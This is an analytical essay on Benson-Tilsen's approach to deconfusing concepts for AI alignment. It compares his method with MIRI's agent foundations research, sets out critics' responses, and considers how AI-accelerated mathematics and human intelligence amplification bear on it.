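The failure Benson-Tilsen describes at greatest length is "silently imputing the ghost in the machine", or attributing one's own mental machinery to another mind without noticing. This is broader than ordinary anthropomorphism, such as assuming that an alien gets angry. For example, when he imagines being a bat, he pictures a ghostly three-dimensional scene built from echoes. Bats probably do think in three dimensions, so the assumption may be correct. But if he doesn't notice that he is making it, he will assume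 that space has to be three-dimensional, and he won't know how to redesign the bat for a world with four dimensions. Similarly, people ask whether an unfamiliar agent would like vanilla or chocolate, and don't think to ask "In what manner does it want?"

His example from AI is a view some people held in 2023, that language models lacked only feedback from the world. These people thought that once the models could try things and see the results, they would learn without limit and become fully general intelligences. Benson-Tilsen suspected that they were imagining how much feedback would improve their own thinking and assuming it would improve the models in the same way. A person who starts to receive feedback already has a great deal of machinery for using it, and he said that language models lacked this machinery.

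Developers have since trained models extensively with feedback and used them as agents that act, observe the result and try again. By late 2026, such agents were doing long software tasks largely on their own, running their code, reading the errors and fixing them.

Other things besides feedback changed in those three years, and success at such tasks doesn't show that a model can learn without limit. Still, these systems can do far more than a reader of the 2023 example would have expected. His point about the reasoning holds up better than his conclusion about the machines. Even if a model does very well with feedback, it is a mistake to infer that from what feedback would do for a person.

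His own work on values runs the same risk, because he uses friendship and picking blueberries, which he knows from experience, to ask what values must be like in any mind. He guards against this by limiting the stronger claim to humans. He doesn't limit the argument from reference in this way, although it relies on how a creature with hands and eyes gets to know a fruit.

### What readers said

The essay drew little discussion. Its LessWrong page has four comments, one of them by Benson-Tilsen. The comments are friendly, and only one reader objects to the method.

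Another reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay called one section probably their favourite thing he had written, and said it had led them to read all the alignment posts on his blog. They already believed that clearing up confusions was the most valuable work they could do, but had lacked a short way to explain that someone who seems confused about a concept may understand the problem better than someone who seems sure of it. They said people often mistake confidence for understanding, and that they had noticed hints of this even among friends who care a lot about reasoning well.

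This reader already agreed with the diagnosis they praise, and doesn't report trying the procedure. Admitting confusion can also become a group habit. The post *We are confused about agency* describes its title as a common "membership signal" in the research culture that grew up around MIRI. Its writer, who is deeply involved in agent foundations, is unsure whether the statement is true. If people in a field earn approval for saying they are confused, their saying so is weaker evidence that the concepts are bad.

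LessWrong lists seven later pages that link to the essay, one post and six comments. Five of the seven date from between November 2025 and March 2026. The post, from January 2026, is about human intelligence amplification, the field Benson-Tilsen now works in. The highest-scoring comment, with 24 points, was posted on 9 March 2026 on the short-form page of another user, Thomas Larsen. No other comment scored more than seven. People still refer to the essay, but mostly in passing, and nothing in the list shows another researcher carrying out the method.

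Benson-Tilsen assessed the work himself that same month, when the organizers of a planned journal for alignment research invited comments. He asked whether they would accept very speculative philosophy, since he thought most of the key questions in alignment lie in areas that lack basic concepts and data. One organizer answered that a new journal could suffer if people thought it even slightly soft, and suggested that someone collect examples of papers it ought to include. Benson-Tilsen said he would put forward Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory. He offered the 2023 essay and the three on values only as examples of the kind of investigation he hoped to see. He thought the essay was too speculative and unclear to submit, but said the material might make a good paper if cut to a fifth of its length.

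### Leave the established sciences alone?

The only developed objection came from Roman Leventov, an independent researcher who writes about intelligence, agency and alignment. He says he only half-read the essay, but he argues that many of the words on Benson-Tilsen's list already belong to working sciences, such as probability theory, causal inference, information theory and physics. He thinks these words don't need to be redefined philosophically, and that the effort should go to subjects that people are still confused about, such as agency, consciousness, decision-making, value and ethics.

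Leventov then asks for two additions. He wants researchers to explain the confused concepts through the established ones rather than through one another, so that a theory of agency would have to fit with causal inference and the theory of learning. He also wants them to test their theories, and suggests building agents from language models to embody a theory of agency or ethics, then watching how they behave in game worlds like those of Minecraft and The Sims, and later in restricted real settings. He thought the tools for this were sufficient or nearly so, and urged someone to write a research proposal and apply for a grant.

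Leventov anticipates the reply that today's sciences aren't final, and that philosophical probing might expose a flaw in one of them that turns out to be the key to alignment. He considers this possible but too unlikely to deserve much effort. He explains his reasons more clearly in an earlier post, *For alignment we should simultaneously use multiple theories*, where he argues that no simple mathematical model can capture human values, so researchers should combine several imperfect ones. In his hypothetical example, one theory covers 90 per cent of what people value, a second raises that to 95, and a third to 97. He would back at most five to seven existing theories and is sceptical of calls for new conceptual approaches. In *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* he also urges independent researchers to join multidisciplinary teams instead of developing distinctive theories of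 agency in relative isolation.

The plan depends on the theories having different gaps. Three theories that each missed 10 per cent of what matters would together miss only 0.1 per cent if their gaps were unrelated, but the full 10 per cent if their gaps were identical. Leventov thinks it very unlikely that all existing theories share a blind spot. Benson-Tilsen's central worry is that they do, because people built them from the same everyday concepts and left the same aspects unexamined. Neither offers a way to measure how much the gaps overlap.

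Benson-Tilsen didn't answer Leventov on the page, but the essay implies a partial reply. He already collects formal concepts and asks what each one fails to do, so he isn't proposing to ignore the sciences. He judges a concept by whether it does what a statement about alignment needs it to do. When researchers formalize corrigibility as uncertainty over utility functions, the mathematics of probability is sound but the deference is lost. This partly supports Leventov, because "doubting oneself" needed work and probability didn't. "World" is a better case for Benson-Tilsen, since the usual formal version leaves out the AI's own thinking. As for grounding agency in physics or learning theory, he denies that any set of concepts is the natural foundation for the rest.

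He has no comparable reply on testing. Nobody has tested the method by experiment, and he admits that weak criticism could ruin it, so he has reason to welcome any outside check. But Leventov's test has a flaw. An agent built from a language model draws on what the model learned from human writing, so it might behave sensibly in Minecraft for reasons that have little to do with the theory it is supposed to embody. Observers who credited the theory would repeat a version of the mistake that Benson-Tilsen warned about with the bat. A fairer trial would compare agents built from the same model with and without the theory, in situations where the theory predicts a difference. Benson-Tilsen's work on values doesn't yet make such predictions.

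## How does it differ from the agent foundations work associated with MIRI?

Benson-Tilsen and the researchers in MIRI's tradition both want to stop being confused about agency before anyone builds a very capable agent. In 2018 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, called this "deconfusion", by which he meant making people able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Benson-Tilsen differs from those researchers over when to write down a formal model and how much to expect from it.

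MIRI's researchers usually formalize early. In 2014 Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote a technical research agenda that split the subject into problems such as how an agent should make decisions and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. They looked for solutions that would work given unlimited computing power. If nobody can write the program even for an infinitely fast computer, the obstacle is a lack of understanding.

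In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant regrouped many of these problems under the name "embedded agency". Textbook models place an agent outside its environment, like a person playing a video game, but a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. Benson-Tilsen found the same problem when he asked what "world" has to include, so the two approaches can reach the same conclusion.

### What a formal model can teach

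One of Demski and Garrabrant's examples shows the formal style. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and decides by proving statements about what follows from each action. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 would give it $5 and taking the $10 would give it nothing. If it finds one, it takes the $5.

If such a proof exists, the agent takes the $5, which makes the first half of the statement true. The second half is also true, but only because logicians count "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" as true whenever the agent doesn't take the $10. So the agent can prove that if the statement has a proof, the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and an agent that searches long enough will find it and take the $5.

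Nobody would build this agent, but its failure shows that the "if" of ordinary logic differs from the "if" people use when they consider an action they won't take. Few people would have noticed this difference by reflecting on the word, and this is the best argument for formalizing early.

Benson-Tilsen's procedure can use such results, but he would start with the concepts behind them. Someone applying the procedure to this example, which his essay doesn't discuss, would ask what people need the idea of an available action for, and would examine it along with "choice" and "self" before settling on a definition. A formal model would then be one more piece of evidence about the concept, whereas in MIRI's style of work it is the main object of study.

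He also doubts that the models describe the part of a mind that matters most. In a note on LessWrong about reflective stability (whether a mind's features survive the changes it makes to itself), he argues that a highly capable mind must have a source of new knowledge, and that gaining knowledge changes a mind deeply. The mind's pursuit of its goals then puts pressure on everything in it, so a feature lasts only if something preserves it. People who want "doesn't kill all humans" to last therefore need to know what kinds of features can last.

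Benson-Tilsen argues that a program that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule is not a real counterexample, even though its beliefs change while the rule stays the same, because the rule describes only the architecture its designers wrote down. A capable program, he says, would come to do its real thinking elsewhere, and the ideas it was testing would no longer be the ones stored under the label "hypotheses". He says the same of the classical agent, which maximizes a utility function. He considers MIRI's older work on decisions and self-modification relevant, but says it doesn't remove this basic problem.

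One reader found the argument too unclear to analyse, especially the steps from new knowledge to deep change and from deep change to pressure on everything. The objection is fair, because Benson-Tilsen doesn't derive the change from anything. He instead compares it to the arrival of human culture, which was not just another biological species.

### Streetlighting, and what is left without it

Benson-Tilsen made his complaint about pace in May 2025, in a LessWrong thread started by Wei Dai, an early contributor to the kind of decision theory that MIRI studies. He said that when he presses researchers to connect their daily work with making AI safe, they answer that they don't know how to make an aligned AI, but that some topic X, such as decisions or planning, seems relevant, and they have a formal version of a small part of X that is interesting or easy to test. They plan to tinker with it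 for a week, a month or a year, and then consider what they have learned about X as a whole.

He calls this streetlighting. The researchers defend it much as Ḥaḥam did, and add that they will eventually reach the central problems because those problems turn up everywhere. Benson-Tilsen thinks this defence is largely correct. His only objections are that the process is probably too slow for alignment, and that researchers could maybe go faster by aiming more directly at the core philosophical problems.

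He referred readers to the 2023 essay for more, but warned that its proposed solution is "barely anything", just a few guesses about method, and that its main point is to discuss the problem. He also thought he had underemphasized the claim that researchers' half-formed concepts and intuitions already contain guidance that nobody has used, and that people could make a lot of progress by bringing these ideas to bear on one another.

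A commenter asked what this work would look like if researchers set aside experiments as too concrete, proofs as too rigid and settled philosophy as insufficient, and what would keep it from becoming merely self-referential. Benson-Tilsen replied "From scratch but not from scratch" and linked to another comment. This barely answers the hardest question about his method. He had given a better answer a year earlier, in a dialogue about an alien computer.

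### The alien computer

In *koan divining alien datastructures from ram activations* (2024), Benson-Tilsen imagines someone who finds a working alien computer and can see only the changing contents of its memory. The program uses a hash table, which stores each item at a location calculated from the item itself, but the investigator has never heard of hash tables. One speaker, Blue, suggests looking for patterns in the memory, but the other, Red, points out that those patterns change with the data and with where the program puts the table.

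Red advises programming a computer to do something difficult and useful. People invented hash tables because they needed them, so an investigator who takes on similar tasks will probably need them too, and will then know what to look for. Blue points out that an automated search could find a program that does the task, and its owner could use the program without understanding it. Red agrees, and says that understanding also involves being able to rebuild the thing, use the idea elsewhere and explain it to someone else.

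For minds, the equivalent of programming a computer is to think well about hard things, observe one's own thinking, change it and see what happens. This provides a source of data other than experiments and proofs. Red compares brain scans to the alien memory and says that people have better access to minds by using one. Red doesn't reject mathematics, and gives it as an example of progress that needs no new observations.

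One reader objected to Red's use of old metaphysical claims, such as "space is necessarily infinite", as evidence of how people think. They said that studying such a claim won't produce the precise mathematical definition of an infinite space. The objection has some force, because people got beyond their intuitions about space largely through mathematics.

Red makes an exception for Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, and says the world would need a Byrnes if it didn't have one. Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen discussed the dialogue in its comments. A reader later called their exchange the closest he had come on LessWrong to a proper debate with someone more hopeful about agent foundations, and urged him to have one.

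### Should formalization be the main work?

John Wentworth, another theorist of agency, shares much of the diagnosis but gave nearly the opposite advice in 2022. He too complains that alignment researchers avoid the hard parts, including "understand agency in general better". But he thinks vague arguments are fairly easy to produce, and that most of the value and difficulty lie in making their concepts operational, meaning precise enough to use in proofs or tests. He thinks this should usually be the centre of a project. In his own work on abstraction, he began with the idea of discarding detail while keeping the information that matters far away, then spent most of his effort finding a definition that fitted the intuitive examples and let him prove the intuitive claims.

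A commenter warned that researchers can become attached to a neat definition and stop noticing what it misses. Wentworth answered that when no definition is right, the concepts were usually already confused. Benson-Tilsen could accept that answer and ask what to do next. Wentworth would discover such confusion by trying to formalize the concepts and failing, much as the $5 agent fails, but Benson-Tilsen expects people to keep the failed definition and forget why they wanted it.

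MIRI's agenda was an attempt to list the important problems. In advice he posted for researchers as tsvibt in November 2025, Benson-Tilsen says nobody can give newcomers such a list, because the field never managed to state the problems well. He tells them to read Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing and not much more.

In the same discussion he extended his comparison with reaching the moon from ancient Greece. He likened most agent foundations work to "mathematicians screwing around". He called this healthy and said it leads in the long run to calculus, which engineers will need for trajectories and fuel, but that it takes "a really really long time". He wants some unknown approach that would get the Greeks to the moon in 100 years, or solve alignment in 50, but he doesn't say that his own method is that approach. He wasn't sure that agent foundations researchers would disagree with him,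 since many might say that their work could take very long. He called his own position "basically just a guess about methodology about theory".

### Is agency confusing, or just complicated?

The 2026 post *We are confused about agency* challenges the premise shared by Benson-Tilsen and MIRI. Its writer sees about a 65 per cent chance that "confused" is the wrong description. Economists, statisticians, computer scientists and others have long studied agency, and the writer thinks their work probably contains most of the concepts needed. The difficulty may be that agency resembles biological life. Living things share some principles, such as evolution, and some limits, such as those from thermodynamics, but work through many different mechanisms. If so, someone who expects one elegant theory of agency will mistake this variety of mechanisms for confusion.

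Benson-Tilsen accepted life as perhaps the best available analogy but used it to argue the opposite. Biologists before Darwin also had a large literature and useful concepts. He suggested that a person who knows nothing of evolution, or of the networks through which genes switch one another on and off, lacks fundamental concepts for understanding life. He thought biologists in 1900 were confused in this way, and guessed that those of 2026 still are. After Linnaeus classified species, someone could have declared biology no longer confusing, because they couldn't imagine the insights still to come.

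The writer called the state of biology before Darwin a potential crux. They suspected that the theory of agency today is more formal, complete and unified than biology was in 1800, but said they didn't know the history well enough to be sure. The history shows that researchers can think they have enough concepts and still lack the main ones. But it can't show that this is true of agency, since the same argument would apply to any subject, including finished ones.

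The writer agreed that people lack the concepts to align an AI, and that even a picture of agency as good as "evolution plus genetics" would not be enough. But the writer thought "We are confused about AI alignment" was a narrower and more useful statement. Benson-Tilsen conceded that people may not need to understand all minds, or even most. He also agreed that his community tends to dismiss academic work too easily, though he had searched several fields himself and found little.

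The writer and Benson-Tilsen still disagreed about what to study. The writer thinks that someone who wants to understand trust between people and an AI should study trust, and that studying the nature of minds in general is a strategic mistake. It is often easier to design one thing that works predictably than to predict how an arbitrary thing will behave. For example, people can write computer programs in a way that lets them verify the programs' behavior. Benson-Tilsen replied that the concepts needed for alignment are central to what a mind is, and that without understanding minds, nobody can tell which parts of one will remain after it changes itself.

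This reply depends on his argument about deep change. If a designer can keep an AI's architecture fixed, the writer's narrower plan looks better. The writer also asked about an entirely missing field between AI, psychology and linguistics, which Benson-Tilsen had once described to Demski. Benson-Tilsen said he didn't know the field's theory. He offered the 2023 essay and its sequels as the closest thing he had, though they were only indirectly related. He also called condensation, Sam Eisenstat's mathematical work on concepts, a "distant spiritual cousin".

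### Is mathematics still too slow?

Benson-Tilsen wrote the 2023 essay and his 2025 advice when mathematicians still did most mathematics at human speed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes AI systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. People and AI systems solved dozens of these problems within a few months, and on 20 November 2026 the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of them. The month before, OpenAI had released results on 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given one model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that the average result used about as much computing as three hours on an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription.

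None of these writers discusses agent foundations, so its prospects have to be inferred. A researcher in MIRI's style chooses an aspect of agency, formalizes it, works out what follows and then asks what the result means for the original question. AI has enormously sped up working out what follows. Doing that step instantly would make the whole process five times as fast if it used to take 80 per cent of a researcher's time, but only 1.25 times as fast if it took 20 per cent. Nobody has published such a breakdown, but the objection that "calculus takes a really long time" is much weaker than it was in 2025.

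Benson-Tilsen cares about the other tasks. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem about a formal agent is correct, but it can't check whether the definition captures what people meant by "corrigible". The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warns that even in mathematics, good open problems could run short. He says anyone can generate endless new problems, but the vast majority aren't worth attention because they reveal nothing further. The same goes for formal models of agency. A faster prover helps researchers who have a good question, but those who don't will just prove more theorems about the wrong thing.

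In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. Revising concepts is very open-ended, so this suggests that AI will speed up MIRI's style of research more than Benson-Tilsen's. However, the tests covered AI research rather than conceptual analysis, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat them as models improve.

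People also have to understand the results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, and he gives this as a reason to keep human understanding central. Deconfusion aims at understanding, so a correct proof that nobody understands doesn't achieve it. Whether any method is too slow also depends on the deadline, which the same progress in AI may be bringing closer.

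### Why he turned to human intelligence

Benson-Tilsen now says alignment is so hard that amplifying human intelligence is a better investment, and that stopping research on more capable AI matters more than either kind of alignment work. By amplification he means raising IQ by 30 or 50 points, enough to make an average person a genius. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, his reasons for favoring it include Yudkowsky's support for the idea and the hope that very clever people would solve alignment.

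His main argument there continues the one about concepts. He argues that nobody knows how to align a very capable AI, or how to stop people from building one, because nobody has the right ideas, and coming up with them takes brainpower. The first serious mistake could be the last, so people have to understand the subject in advance instead of learning by trial and error. If ordinary science is too slow and his own method is a guess, it makes sense to want better thinkers. He also expects other benefits, such as large numbers of obviously brilliant people warning against such an AI, which would make it harder for its builders to carry on.

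In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he collects reasons this could backfire, not all of which he believes. Speculative research on new kinds of AI also depends on difficult ideas, so smarter people would speed it up, possibly more than they would speed up regulation, which depends more on patient explanation and negotiation. Alignment might still not be solved before someone builds dangerous AI, since building an aligned AI probably requires the same dangerous advances as building any other AI.

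Timing is also a problem for his plan. He thinks the most feasible method is reprogenetics, which lets parents influence the genes of their future children, and he expects it to do little for people already alive. He gives substantial probability both to very capable AI arriving within ten years, when those children would still be at school, and to its taking many decades. His plan requires the longer timeline, which would also give agent foundations researchers decades to work, with machines to prove their theorems.
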